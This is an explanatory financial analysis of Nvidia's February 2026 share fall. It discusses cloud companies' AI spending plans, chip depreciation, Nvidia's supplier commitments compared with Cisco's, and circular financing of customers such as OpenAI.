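The ordinary S&P 500 is a poor benchmark here because it includes Nvidia, which accounted for more than three quarters of the index's loss on 26 February. Comparing Nvidia partly with itself brings its abnormal return closer to zero. The third row of the table excludes Nvidia, but the remaining index still gives a lot of weight to Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom, which may have fallen for the same reason. The equal-weighted index largely avoids both problems, but it gives every software company as much weight as the largest companies, so the software recovery may have raised it.

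Nvidia lost about 6% relative to the average large company but only a little over 2% relative to the semiconductor index, so most of the fall needs an explanation that also covers other chipmakers. The index includes Nvidia itself, but this has little effect on the comparison. If Nvidia made up a tenth of the index, the other members fell by 2.9% on average and Nvidia's abnormal return would be −2.5%.

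These figures depend on the assumption that b is 1. If Nvidia normally moves 1.3 times as much as the semiconductor index, its abnormal return shrinks from −2.3% to −1.3%. If it normally moves 1.5 times as much as the equal-weighted S&P 500, its abnormal return against that index grows slightly, to −6.4%. Neither change alters the conclusion that most of the fall was common to chipmakers.

Nvidia's results were also news about its competitors. When the largest seller of AI chips disappoints investors, they may also lower their hopes for AMD and Broadcom. If so, subtracting the industry's fall removes part of the effect of Nvidia's own report. The −2.3% measures how much worse Nvidia did than its industry, so it would then understate the full effect of the results.

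Researchers also compare an abnormal return with the share's normal daily movement. Between 21 January and 25 February, Nvidia's daily price changes had a standard deviation, a measure of their typical size, of 2.3%. The 6.1% loss against the average company was more than two and a half times that, which is clearly unusual. The gap with other chipmakers, also 2.3%, was about one standard deviation. A proper test would compare it with the normal daily gap between Nvidia and the semiconductor index. That is probably smaller than Nvidia's total movement, so the 2.3% gap may be somewhat unusual but is hardly dramatic.

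### Spending doubts or the closing of paired bets

The remaining explanations are doubts about spending and the closing of paired bets. Either would produce a fall among chipmakers without a general fall in the market. Either could also explain the rise in software shares. Funds closing paired bets have to buy software shares, while investors who had begun to doubt that AI would pay off might buy them because they had less reason to fear AI as a threat to software companies.

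Software companies also had good news of their own. Salesforce rose 4.0% on Thursday after publishing its results, despite a cautious forecast. It had also added $50 billion to its share buyback program. Huang told CNBC that markets were wrong about the danger AI posed to software firms. The software recovery had begun earlier in the week, when Nvidia was rising too, and funds closing paired bets would have been selling Nvidia on those days. Some funds may have waited for Nvidia's results first, but they cannot have caused the whole software rebound.

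On Thursday morning the whole chip industry fell together, and at 1 p.m. Nvidia was down only 0.3 percentage points more than the semiconductor index. That fits doubts about AI spending better than the afternoon's prices do. From 1 p.m. to the close, Nvidia fell a further 1.3% while the semiconductor index recovered by 0.8% and the software fund rose by 1.1%. A new wave of worry about AI spending should have hurt the other chipmakers too. Funds selling Nvidia and buying software would produce the afternoon's pattern, but so would one large shareholder selling Nvidia while everything else was recovering.

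Investors traded 361 million Nvidia shares on Thursday, about twice the daily average of the previous five weeks. Funds closing large positions would increase trading, but trading is usually heavy after results, so the volume is weak evidence that they did. Records of how many software shares funds had borrowed would be better evidence, because that number should drop as funds close their bets against those shares.

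Another problem with the spending explanation, which prices cannot resolve, is that the doubts were not new. At 4:46 on Thursday morning, Oreskovic (2026) used them in *Wall Street’s beef with Nvidia’s blowout earnings* to explain why Nvidia had risen by less than 1%. By the evening, other reporters were using them to explain a 5.5% fall. If these doubts caused the fall, something must have made investors take them more seriously.

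Nvidia's call with analysts may have pushed the shares down. According to Kiplinger's running record, they were up 2.5% when the call began, 1.7% when Huang started to speak and 0.1% half an hour in, by which time he had answered the question about whether customers could keep increasing their budgets. Investors who had hoped for firmer evidence about 2027 did not get it. However, after-hours prices are unreliable, and the shares were up 0.8% again shortly before the market opened on Thursday.

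Both explanations can be true. A fund manager who had doubts about 2027 after the call, and a large profit on a bet against software shares, had reason to sell Nvidia and buy software shares on the same day.

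## The cloud companies' spending plans for 2026

Reporters blamed Nvidia's fall on doubts that had been building for four weeks, since its biggest customers began to publish their results. Microsoft and Meta reported on 28 January, Alphabet on 4 February and Amazon on 5 February. All four were spending far more on data centers than a year before, but Meta's shares jumped while shares in the other three fell.

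### What each company announced

Microsoft's capital spending reached $37.5 billion in the three months to December, 66% more than a year earlier. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said on the results call that about two thirds had gone on short-lived equipment, mainly GPUs and general-purpose processors (Microsoft, 2026). She gave no total for the year. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose 39%, but the shares were down nearly 6% after hours, according to Neowin's *Microsoft's $81B quarter not enough to offset record AI spending*.

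Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley told Hood he thought the shares were falling because capital spending was growing faster than investors had expected, and Azure perhaps a little slower. Hood replied that Azure's growth understated the benefit of the spending, because Microsoft gave many of its new GPUs to its own products, such as the Copilot assistant, and to its researchers. She said Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters. Azure's actual growth was 39%, so this is a weak defense unless she meant well over 40%.

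Meta planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025 (Meta, 2026). Its shares still rose as much as 10% on the evening it reported fourth-quarter results, according to *Meta stock climbs on Q4 earnings beat*. Quarterly revenue had grown 24% to $59.9 billion, about $1.5 billion above analysts' consensus forecast.

Meta told investors that, despite the spending, it expected its operating income, the profit before interest and tax, to exceed the $83.3 billion it had earned in 2025. It also forecast total expenses of $162 billion to $169 billion, so its revenue would have to reach at least $245 billion to $252 billion, a rise of 22% to 26%. Revenue had grown 22% in 2025, so Meta was in effect forecasting growth at least as fast in 2026.

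Alphabet expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion, about twice the $91.4 billion it spent in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The middle of that range was more than 50% higher than analysts' forecasts, which IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars* put at $115 billion to $120 billion, depending on the data provider. In a results statement reprinted by the stockbroker James Sharp, Alphabet said it needed the money to meet customer demand. Demand was strong, with Google Cloud's revenue up 48%, and the unit's operating margin had risen from 17.5% to 30.1%. Alphabet's shares were down about 2% before the market opened the next morning, according to Parameter.

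Investors reacted worst to Amazon, whose shares sank 10% after it said it expected to invest about $200 billion in 2026, GeekWire reported. Wall Street had expected $160 billion, according to CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings*. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told analysts the plan was not "some sort of quixotic top-line grab" and said he was confident of strong returns. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had just grown 24%, its fastest rate in 13 quarters.

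Amazon's total also covers the warehouses for its online shop, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Amazon had other bad news that evening besides the spending plan. Its profit had missed forecasts, and it expected operating income of $16.5 billion to $21.5 billion in the next quarter, compared with $18.4 billion a year earlier.

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together planned to spend $490 billion to $520 billion in 2026. If Microsoft kept spending at the rate of its latest quarter, the four would spend $640 billion to $670 billion that year.

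### Why the reactions differed

Fortune argued that investors reward spending they think is warranted and punish spending they fear will not pay off. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't explain why they trusted Meta more than Amazon. The size of the surprise doesn't explain it either, since Alphabet's planned spending exceeded forecasts by about twice the percentage that Amazon's did, yet its shares fell much less.

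In another article, Fortune (2026) quoted the analyst Gil Luria, who imagined shareholders telling the companies "you're investing all our money". Some companies were closer to doing so than others. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how much more cash each company's operations would have to produce in 2026 to cover the midpoint of its spending plan. Alphabet's free cash flow comes from BitcoinMiningStock's *Alphabet Inc. Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*, and Amazon's 2025 spending is its cash from operations minus its free cash flow.

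| | Capital spending, 2025 | Plan for 2026 | Free cash flow, 2025 | Extra cash needed | First share reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 128 | 200 | 11 | 61 | −10% |
| Alphabet | 91 | 180 | 73 | 15 | −2% |
| Meta | 72 | 125 | 44 | 9 | up to +10% |

To pay for its 2026 spending plans without borrowing or running down its savings, Amazon would need its operations to produce 43% more cash than in 2025, when the increase was 20%. Meta would need only 8% more, after an increase of 27% in 2025.

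Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and these first reactions come mostly from thin trading outside normal hours. Microsoft also doesn't fit the pattern very well, because it still had free cash flow of $5.9 billion in the quarter and Hood expected capital spending to dip in the next one. Investors seem to have had other worries. Analysts asked about Azure's growth and about Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI, which accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion of revenue that business customers had contracted for but Microsoft had not yet earned.

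Meta's spending was also simpler for investors to assess. Meta uses its data centers mainly for its own services and advertising, so investors don't have to judge whether cloud tenants can pay. As evidence of a return, Kress said on Nvidia's February call that a new AI model had raised conversions on Instagram (purchases and other actions that follow an ad) by more than 1% (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia’s record quarter and what it signals for CFOs*). An extra 1% on all of Meta's advertising revenue would bring in about $2 billion a year, but Meta would need many such gains to justify spending $125 billion.

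### How the spending reaches the accounts

A cloud company pays for its chips at once but deducts the price from its profit in equal parts over the years it expects the chips to be useful. This yearly charge is called depreciation.

Suppose a company pays $100 billion for chips that bring in $30 billion a year, after running costs, for six years. If it assumes the chips will last six years, it records $16.7 billion a year in depreciation. If it assumes they will last three, it records $33.3 billion a year for three years and nothing after that. The table shows the results in billions of dollars, before tax and interest.

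| Year | Cash in or out | Profit, assuming six years | Profit, assuming three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −70 | 13.3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 30 | 13.3 | −3.3 |
| 3 | 30 | 13.3 | −3.3 |
| 4 | 30 | 13.3 | 30 |
| 5 | 30 | 13.3 | 30 |
| 6 | 30 | 13.3 | 30 |
| **Total** | **80** | **80** | **80** |

The assumption doesn't change the cash or the total profit, but it determines whether the company reports a healthy profit or a loss in the first three years. An investor who values the company at a multiple of its current profit would therefore pay far more for it under the six-year assumption.

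If the assumption is wrong and the chips become worthless after three years, they will have brought in $90 billion and the owner will have lost $10 billion, whatever depreciation schedule it used. With a six-year schedule, it would report profits of $13.3 billion in each of the first two years, then a loss of $36.7 billion in the third, when it would have to write off the $50 billion still on its books.

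Depreciation also lags behind capital spending when that spending is growing. Meta's capital spending in 2025 was $72.2 billion, but it charged only $18.6 billion of depreciation and similar costs against that year's profit. Meta could meet its forecast of higher operating income in 2026 and still run short of cash, because operating income deducts depreciation but not the purchases themselves. Most of the depreciation on the chips it bought in 2026 would reduce profits in later years.

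Microsoft's figures show roughly how much the assumed life of servers matters. Two thirds of its quarterly capital spending is $25 billion. Spread over six years, the period Hood said Microsoft uses to depreciate its servers, that adds about $4.2 billion a year to costs. Over three years it would add $8.3 billion. For a full year of purchases at the same rate, the difference would be $16.7 billion a year, or about 11% of Microsoft's operating income at the time. That would reduce profit seriously but not eliminate it, because Microsoft earns so much from its older businesses.

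### How long the chips will last

Burry, whose warning about Nvidia's supply commitments appeared on the day its shares fell, had argued in November 2025 that cloud companies were overestimating how long their chips would stay useful. Nvidia brings out faster and more efficient chips every year or two. An older chip may still work, but customers will pay less to rent it once a new one can do the same job more cheaply. If he is right, a cloud company that spreads a chip's cost over five or six years is recording too little expense now, which overstates its current profits and will reduce its later ones.

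Kress replied for Nvidia that month that its CUDA software kept the hardware efficient and long-lasting (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent*). Huang made a similar point in February when he said that six-year-old GPUs were still in full use.

This is good evidence that the chips do not physically wear out in three years. It is weaker evidence about what they will earn, because Huang was describing a shortage, in which customers will rent almost anything. Kress's own figures on how cheaply Blackwell produces tokens support Burry's side, because if new chips become plentiful, owners of the old ones will have to cut their rents drastically or retire them.

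On Microsoft's January earnings call, Mark Moerdler of the research firm Bernstein noted that the company depreciated its servers over six years, while its customers' contracts lasted two and a half years on average. He asked how investors could be sure of enough revenue from the servers after those contracts ended. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said the average was misleading because it included short contracts for office software. She said most of the GPUs Microsoft was buying "are already contracted for most of their useful life", and those for some of its largest customers were sold for their entire useful life.

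A contract of that length partly answers Burry. If a customer has agreed to pay a fixed rent for six years, the owner need not worry that the market rent will fall in year four. But the customer must be able to pay for all six years, even after cheaper chips appear. OpenAI was by far the largest of these customers. When Brent Thill of Jefferies asked about that exposure on the same call, Hood said only that Microsoft felt good about the partnership and that the other 55% of its contracts came from a wide range of customers. Her defense also does not cover the GPUs that Microsoft keeps for Copilot and research, which no outside customer has agreed to rent.

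Nobody could settle the dispute in 2026, because most of the chips in question were less than three years old. The best test will be the price of renting Blackwell systems once supply catches up with demand.

A short chip life could be good or bad for Nvidia. If AI services earn enough, cloud companies will replace their chips sooner and buy more from Nvidia. If AI services don't earn enough, the companies will discover that their data centers never made the reported profits and will cut their orders. Burry was betting on the second outcome.

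### The February doubts eight months later

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that the four cloud companies had raised their 2026 spending plans by the end of October. Investors who sold Nvidia in February because they expected these customers to cut their budgets were wrong. The table is in billions of dollars.

| | Plan in January or February | Plan in October |
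|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 200 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 175 to 185 | up to 205 |
| Microsoft | no yearly figure | about 170 |
| Meta | 115 to 135 | up to 145 |

The October plans add up to as much as $740 billion, about 80% more than the roughly $410 billion the four companies spent in 2025.

The cloud companies' revenue grew too. In July, the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *科技巨头AI投资狂潮 总投入突破1万亿美元* (2026) that cloud growth had sped up at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and that the shares of Amazon and Microsoft had risen as a result. Google Cloud grew 82% in the second quarter, and its revenue more than doubled in the third, according to FN2's *Earnings Intelligence*. Meta's revenue rose 28% in the second quarter. So far, these results had supported Huang's claim that computing power brings revenue.

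Two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, accounted for about half of the cloud companies' order books, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. Some of the growth therefore depended on whether AI developers could keep raising money.

In the second quarter Alphabet spent $5.9 billion more than its operations brought in, for the first time ever, according to a report carried by the radio station WDEZ. Meta's free cash flow fell 91% from a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that by the third quarter Microsoft was the only one of the four companies whose operations still covered its capital spending. Huang had said in February that he was confident his customers' cash flow would grow. Cash from operations may have grown, but at the other three companies spending on data centers grew faster.

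These shortfalls do not by themselves mean that the data centers are bad investments. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of the chips from the depreciation example in its first year and increases its purchases by 80% a year. It will be short by $70 billion in the first year, $96 billion in the second and $143 billion in the third, even though every batch eventually earns back 1.8 times what it cost. If the customers instead disappeared in the fourth year, the purchases would be a terrible mistake, but the company's accounts for the first three years would look much the same.

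Alphabet's shareholders reacted in July much as Nvidia's had in February. Alphabet's second-quarter revenue beat the consensus by 2.2% (Kataria, 2026, *Alphabet postQ*), but the company raised its spending plan and its shares fell by nearly 7%. Fortune (2026) attributed the fall to negative cash flow and a warning that spending would be "significantly" higher in 2027. FN2 put the abnormal return at −5.7%, so most of the drop was specific to Alphabet. Paper gains on its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic made up 69% of its $112 billion profit. The shares rose by 1.6% after the third-quarter results, according to FN2, so investors were not punishing every increase in spending.

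Investors seemed less patient on 30 October, when the Nasdaq fell 2.9%, the S&P 500 fell 1.8%, and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributed the falls partly to the cloud companies' spending and partly to a weak forecast from Intel. As with Nvidia's fall, it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

### Commitments, debt and 2027

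One year's capital spending doesn't include what the companies have committed to pay later. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a Bloomberg count of these commitments at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, a software company that has also become a large builder of AI data centers. Alphabet had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta more than $800 billion. Across the five companies, future leases made up $1.3 trillion and other orders $1.9 trillion.

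The $3 trillion includes some leases that run for 30 years, and a $300 billion lease over that time costs only $10 billion a year. The total also includes consumer hardware at Meta and content deals at Alphabet and Amazon. But it leaves out existing leases and debt, and its Microsoft figures date from June, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 pointed out in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Most of these commitments do not yet appear as debts in the companies' accounts. In August, Morgan Stanley estimated such off-balance-sheet commitments at about $3 trillion for seven companies including Nvidia, on top of $770 billion of debts and leases already on their books, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026).

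The commitments are reassuring for Nvidia's shareholders in the short run, because a company that has leased a building for decades has a strong reason to fill it with chips. They also make mistakes harder to correct. A cloud company that lost confidence in AI in February could have saved a good deal of money by stopping, but one that stopped in October would still have had to pay for buildings and electricity it did not need.

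The companies were also borrowing more. Meta raised $29.9 billion at the end of 2025, doubling its long-term debt to $58.7 billion. In the first half of 2026 the big technology companies issued $194 billion of highly rated debt and were on course for about $250 billion over the year, or a third of their capital spending, according to SentiSense's *Big Tech's $3 Trillion Hidden AI Commitments Spotlight Investment Surge*. Lenders evidently still trusted them, but the companies' plans now depended on that trust, whereas earlier each could pay for its data centers out of its own profits. Oracle, whose free cash flow turned negative before the others', did not expect it to be positive again until 2028.

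J.P. Morgan's analysts had linked Nvidia's fall in February to uncertainty about 2027. By October there was some guidance, although Alphabet gave no figure for its "significantly" higher spending. Evercore and Bank of America forecast AI-related capital spending of $1 trillion in 2027, and Goldman Sachs expected nearly $1.2 trillion. Compared with the 2026 plans, those forecasts imply growth of roughly 35% to 60%, after about 80% in 2026. Even the optimists therefore expected Nvidia's biggest customers to increase their budgets more slowly, though the increase in dollars could still be larger than in 2026.

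## Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers

Nvidia has to guess how much its customers will spend long before they pay. At the end of January 2026 it had promised its suppliers $95.2 billion for parts and factory time that it had not yet received. Burry called the figure troubling on the day the shares fell, while most analysts welcomed it. By late October the total had reached $390 billion.

### Why Nvidia orders so early

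Besides chips and memory, a finished Nvidia system needs substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of the machine. When the factories that make these parts are full, Nvidia can get more only if a supplier expands, which takes years. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese manufacturer, would expand its substrate capacity for Nvidia more than three and a half times. Production is due to begin in the second half of 2027 and the full capacity is due in the third quarter of 2028. The new capacity will serve only Nvidia, and Kinsus would have little use for it if Nvidia no longer wanted it. Kinsus therefore has good reason to want a long contract before it builds.

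Other suppliers are in a similar position. According to Krasnova, Burry said in his February post that TSMC had needed long-term contracts and advance payments to reserve capacity for Nvidia's very complex chips. Uko (2026) reported in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* that by October Nvidia was also paying to reserve capacity through 2028 for substrates, chip testing and packaging, the step that joins chips and memory into one unit.

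Early orders also protect Nvidia from rising prices. Memory had become much more expensive by February, yet Nvidia's gross margin rose. According to the investment blogger Jason (2026), in *NVIDIA 4Q26 Earnings Review*, Goldman Sachs thought the margin rose because Nvidia had ordered so much memory in 2025, before prices went up.

### What happens if demand drops

These orders are risky because Nvidia cannot cancel many of them. If customers buy less than Nvidia expected, it still has to pay for the parts. Once it concludes that it will never use them, it must deduct their cost from its profit.

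Suppose Nvidia orders $25 billion of parts for systems it expects to sell for $100 billion, which is about its usual margin. Customers then buy only 60% of the systems, and the remaining parts are worthless.

| Billions of dollars | As planned | After the drop in demand |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 60 |
| Cost of the parts used | 25 | 15 |
| Write-off of unused parts | 0 | 10 |
| **Gross profit** | **75** | **35** |

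Revenue falls by 40% and gross profit by 53%. Lost sales account for $30 billion of the $40 billion fall in gross profit, and the write-off accounts for the other $10 billion. At a 75% margin, the profit Nvidia would have made on each unsold system is three times the cost of the wasted parts.

Nvidia could also try to avoid the write-off by cutting prices. It would recover the cost of its parts even if it sold its products at a quarter of the normal price, though customers would expect a similar discount on everything else. Multi-year orders for parts are a more serious problem, because a company can owe money for parts meant for sales that never happen.

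### The figures in February

Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in the three months to January, according to Fortune (2026). It also held $21.4 billion of inventory. The company said it had "strategically secured inventory and capacity to meet demand beyond the next several quarters".

Sources disagree on how much the commitments had grown in a year. Sherwood News reported that Burry compared the $95.2 billion with $16.1 billion a year earlier, a sixfold rise. Arya, the Bank of America analyst, wrote that they had more than tripled, which implies a starting figure slightly under $32 billion. A series that Jason attributes to Bernstein puts the year-earlier figure at $45.1 billion.

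Arya's figure is the most plausible. Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*, a summary of Nvidia's results call in November 2025, reports that commitments rose 63% in the quarter to October, so they must have been about $31 billion in July. If they had been $45.1 billion in January 2025, they would have shrunk by almost a third by July, during a boom. The Bernstein figure probably includes other purchases, such as cloud services, which Nvidia reports separately from its supply commitments. Burry's $16.1 billion matches the amount Nvidia reported for January 2024, so the sixfold rise seems to have taken two years. A threefold rise in one year was still much faster than Nvidia's revenue growth of 65%.

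### Burry's argument and the example of Cisco

Burry added Nvidia's inventory to its commitments, for a total of about $117 billion, and compared this with the cash Nvidia's operations produce in a year, which was $102.7 billion in fiscal 2026. The comparison makes Nvidia's position look a little worse than it was, because Nvidia already owned the inventory. It still had to pay the $95.2 billion in commitments, and it held $62.6 billion in cash and securities.

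He also argued that Nvidia's money was tied up in production for longer than before. This was true over the year to January 2026. In January 2025, Nvidia had $10.1 billion of inventory (Game Industry Library, 2025), enough for about 86 days at that quarter's cost of sales. A year later it had enough for about 115 days. Jason was less worried, because the figure had fallen by four days since October and was far below the 212 days Nvidia reached in its slump of fiscal 2023. Complete racks also take longer to build than single chips, so some increase was to be expected.

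Burry compared Nvidia to Cisco, which sold networking equipment during the internet boom of the late 1990s. By his account, Cisco increased its orders because it expected revenue to keep growing by 50% a year. When customers cut their technology budgets in 2001, Cisco wrote off about 40% of its inventory and supply orders, and its shares collapsed. Its gross margin during the boom had been around 65%, not far below Nvidia's 71% in fiscal 2026. Burry thought Nvidia's margin depended on scarcity and would also fall quickly if demand weakened.

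The comparison shows that a profitable market leader can misjudge demand badly, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely Nvidia is to do so. Burry's argument did not depend on a general collapse in AI. He pointed out that export bans and sanctions had already cut off demand suddenly, including for Nvidia in China.

### The case for the orders

Bernstein saw the same numbers as good news. Its analyst Stacy Rasgon wrote that demand was "showing absolutely zero signs of slowing". Jason quoted the firm as saying that the commitments showed Nvidia could meet growing demand through 2027. Kress had said much the same on the February call.

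Nvidia knows more than outside investors about what its customers plan to buy, and it loses money if it orders too much. Its $95.2 billion in commitments is therefore real evidence of strong demand. But Cisco's managers also knew their customers and had their own money at risk. In a shortage, customers may order extra to make sure they get enough, and a seller can easily mistake the excess for lasting demand.

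Firm contracts would be better evidence. According to Jason, Nvidia told Citi that all its agreements with Meta were firm, while part of Meta's business with rival chipmakers was optional. A firm contract moves the risk from Nvidia to its customer for as long as the customer can pay. Meta probably can, but it is less certain that the smaller AI cloud companies can, and their purchases were growing faster.

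The orders also help Nvidia because rivals cannot buy the same capacity. Rasgon wondered whether anyone else could get any high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside a GPU. Arya thought the commitments could make Nvidia the most dependable supplier in an AI market that might double to $1.4 trillion within a few years. A cloud company that prefers AMD's chips may still buy Nvidia's if AMD cannot deliver.

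### How much Nvidia could have lost

If Nvidia had written off 40% of the $117 billion, as Burry says Cisco did, it would have lost about $47 billion, or 36% of its fiscal 2026 operating income of $130.4 billion. The remaining $84 billion would still have been slightly more than its operating income the year before.

A write-off that large would be very unlikely unless sales also fell. If Nvidia's revenue halved from its fiscal 2026 level, to $108 billion, with costs per product and operating expenses unchanged, it would earn about $54 billion before the write-off and $7 billion after it. If its gross margin also fell to 60%, it would lose about $5 billion after the write-off. Krasnova quotes Burry as warning that a downturn could threaten the company's existence. Based on the February figures, such a collapse would have wiped out the profit and most of the share price, but Nvidia had enough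 cash to survive.

Nvidia's own write-downs have been much smaller. The largest in the boom was the $4.5 billion charge on H20 chips for China in the quarter to April 2025. It covered chips in stock and orders that Nvidia could no longer use. Without the charge, the quarter's gross margin would have been 71% instead of about 61%. Nvidia recovered $180 million of the charge in the following quarter. In the more ordinary three months to October 2025, its inventory provisions were $378 million, or 2.5% of its cost of sales, according to Game Industry Library.

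A write-off in February proportionally as large as Cisco's would have been ten times the H20 charge. The H20 charge also arose in mild conditions, because only one product in one country lost its buyers. Demand was strong everywhere else, so Nvidia could put factory time and any interchangeable parts to other uses. It could not do that if all its customers cut back at the same time.

### From $95 billion to $390 billion

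Nvidia's commitments grew modestly in spring 2026, then more than doubled over the next three months. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* gives $279 billion for July, up from $119 billion in April, and attributes the increase mainly to memory. By late October they had reached $390 billion, which Schilling identifies as supply commitments in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts the total at $540 billion including commitments to customers.

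Nvidia was also selling far more by then, so the table compares the commitments with its cost of sales, the direct cost of the products it sold in the quarter. Dividing the commitments by the cost of sales shows how many quarters the orders would last if sales stayed level. The last column applies Burry's 40% to the commitments but not to inventory, and compares the resulting loss with operating income over the previous four quarters. The October 2026 figures use the revenue and operating income reported in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026).

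| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Cost of sales in the quarter | Quarters of supply | 40% write-off as a share of yearly operating income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $15.2 billion | 3.3 | 18% |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | $17.0 billion | 5.6 | 29% |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $20.5 billion | 5.8 | 29% |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $24.1 billion | 11.6 | 56% |
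| October 2026 | $390 billion | about $29 billion | 13.4 | 65% |

The orders Burry criticized in February turned out to be well judged. Over the next three quarters, Nvidia's cost of sales was about $74 billion, or 78% of the $95.2 billion it had committed. If revenue reaches the $130 billion Nvidia forecast for the following quarter, the commitments will have lasted less than four quarters instead of 5.6. Had Nvidia ordered more cautiously, it would have had to turn customers away.

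His argument nevertheless fits the later figures better than the ones he was writing about. Nvidia's profits grew very quickly, but its commitments to suppliers grew faster. Commitments and inventory together equaled 1.1 years of operating cash flow in January and 2.3 years by July.

The reliance on memory makes the risk harder to judge. Some of the increase may reflect higher prices rather than more parts. Memory may also be easier to use in a later product than a chip designed for one system. But memory prices have often risen and fallen sharply, and if Nvidia agreed to fixed prices during a shortage, it could pay far more than competitors who buy later.

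Of the $279 billion of orders in July, Nvidia expected to pay $92 billion by January 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029 and only $12 billion later. If a similar share of the $390 billion is due by January 2029, Nvidia will have to take about $42 billion of supplies a quarter until then, compared with the $29 billion it used in the October quarter.

Nvidia would therefore need sales to average more than 40% above that quarter's level to use everything it has ordered. Meeting its own forecast would be enough. According to Gerut (2026), in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, the company predicted in August that revenue would grow 70% in fiscal 2028, while analysts had expected 44%. If sales stayed at the October level, Nvidia would have more than $100 billion of unused supplies by January 2029, even though its customers had not cut their spending.

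## OpenAI's finances and Nvidia's investments in its customers

Nvidia was ordering parts years ahead, but not all of its customers could afford the finished systems, and it helped some of them find the money. By July 2026 it held $99 billion of stakes in other companies, including the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A month later it promised to cover part of OpenAI's rent on a huge data center site if OpenAI failed to pay. Critics call such deals circular financing and worry that they make demand for Nvidia's chips look stronger than it is.

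### How circular financing works

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. For example, a chipmaker might pay $40 million for shares in a young AI company. The AI company adds $20 million from other investors and buys $60 million of chips, which cost the chipmaker $15 million to make. The chipmaker reports $60 million of revenue and $45 million of gross profit. It does not deduct the $40 million from its profit, because it still owns the shares. But its cash has grown by only $5 million (60 − 15 − 40).

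The next year, the AI company's users may pay enough for it to buy another $60 million of chips from its own revenue. If they pay almost nothing and the chipmaker refuses to invest again, the AI company closes and its shares become worthless.

| Millions of dollars | Users pay | Users don't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit, year 1 | 45 | 45 |
| Change in cash, year 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Gross profit, year 2 | 45 | 0 |
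| Write-off of the shares, year 2 | 0 | −40 |
| Change in cash, year 2 | 45 | 0 |
| **Profit over both years** | **90** | **5** |

The chipmaker's accounts for the first year are identical in both cases. A shareholder who values the company at 20 times its profit would add $900 million to its value for that first sale, even though in the second case the company earns $5 million from the whole relationship.

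The arrangement is sound if the customer earns enough from its own users to pay for the chips, or will do so before its investors stop funding it. But if the customer can keep buying only because the supplier keeps investing, the arrangement hides weak demand.

The effect of investing in a customer also depends on whether the supplier could have sold the same chips to someone else. In a shortage it could, so the investment hardly changes its total sales and mainly affects who gets the chips. Huang described such a shortage on Nvidia's February call. Once supply catches up with demand, the same investment supports sales that would not otherwise happen.

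### From $100 billion to $30 billion

OpenAI (2025) announced the best-known of these deals on 22 September 2025, a letter of intent with Nvidia to install Nvidia systems drawing at least 10 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as ten large nuclear reactors produce. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as each gigawatt came into use. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026, and the two companies hoped to settle the details within weeks.

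They had still not done so four months later. On 1 February 2026 Huang told reporters in Taipei that the $100 billion "was never a commitment", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026). He said OpenAI had invited Nvidia to invest up to that amount, and Nvidia would consider each funding round separately. Huang was right that the letter had described only an intention, but anyone who had counted on the $100 billion now had reason to doubt it. The day before, he had said that Nvidia would join OpenAI's current round with possibly "the largest investment we've ever made" (Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says New OpenAI Investment May Be Largest Yet* (2026)).

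Nvidia wrote in the annual report accompanying its February results that it was finalizing an investment and partnership agreement with OpenAI but could give "no assurance" that it would complete one. The statement appears in the section titled *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*.

OpenAI announced the funding round on 27 February, the day after Nvidia's shares fell. According to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank were each investing $30 billion and Amazon $50 billion, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. More investors joined, and the round closed about a month later at $122 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Nvidia supplied about a quarter of the money and got about 3.5% of the company.

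The main published conditions applied to Amazon, which would pay $35 billion of its $50 billion investment only if OpenAI sold shares to the public or reached a technological milestone. RTÉ identified the milestone as artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches human ability, and noted that the term is sometimes ill-defined.

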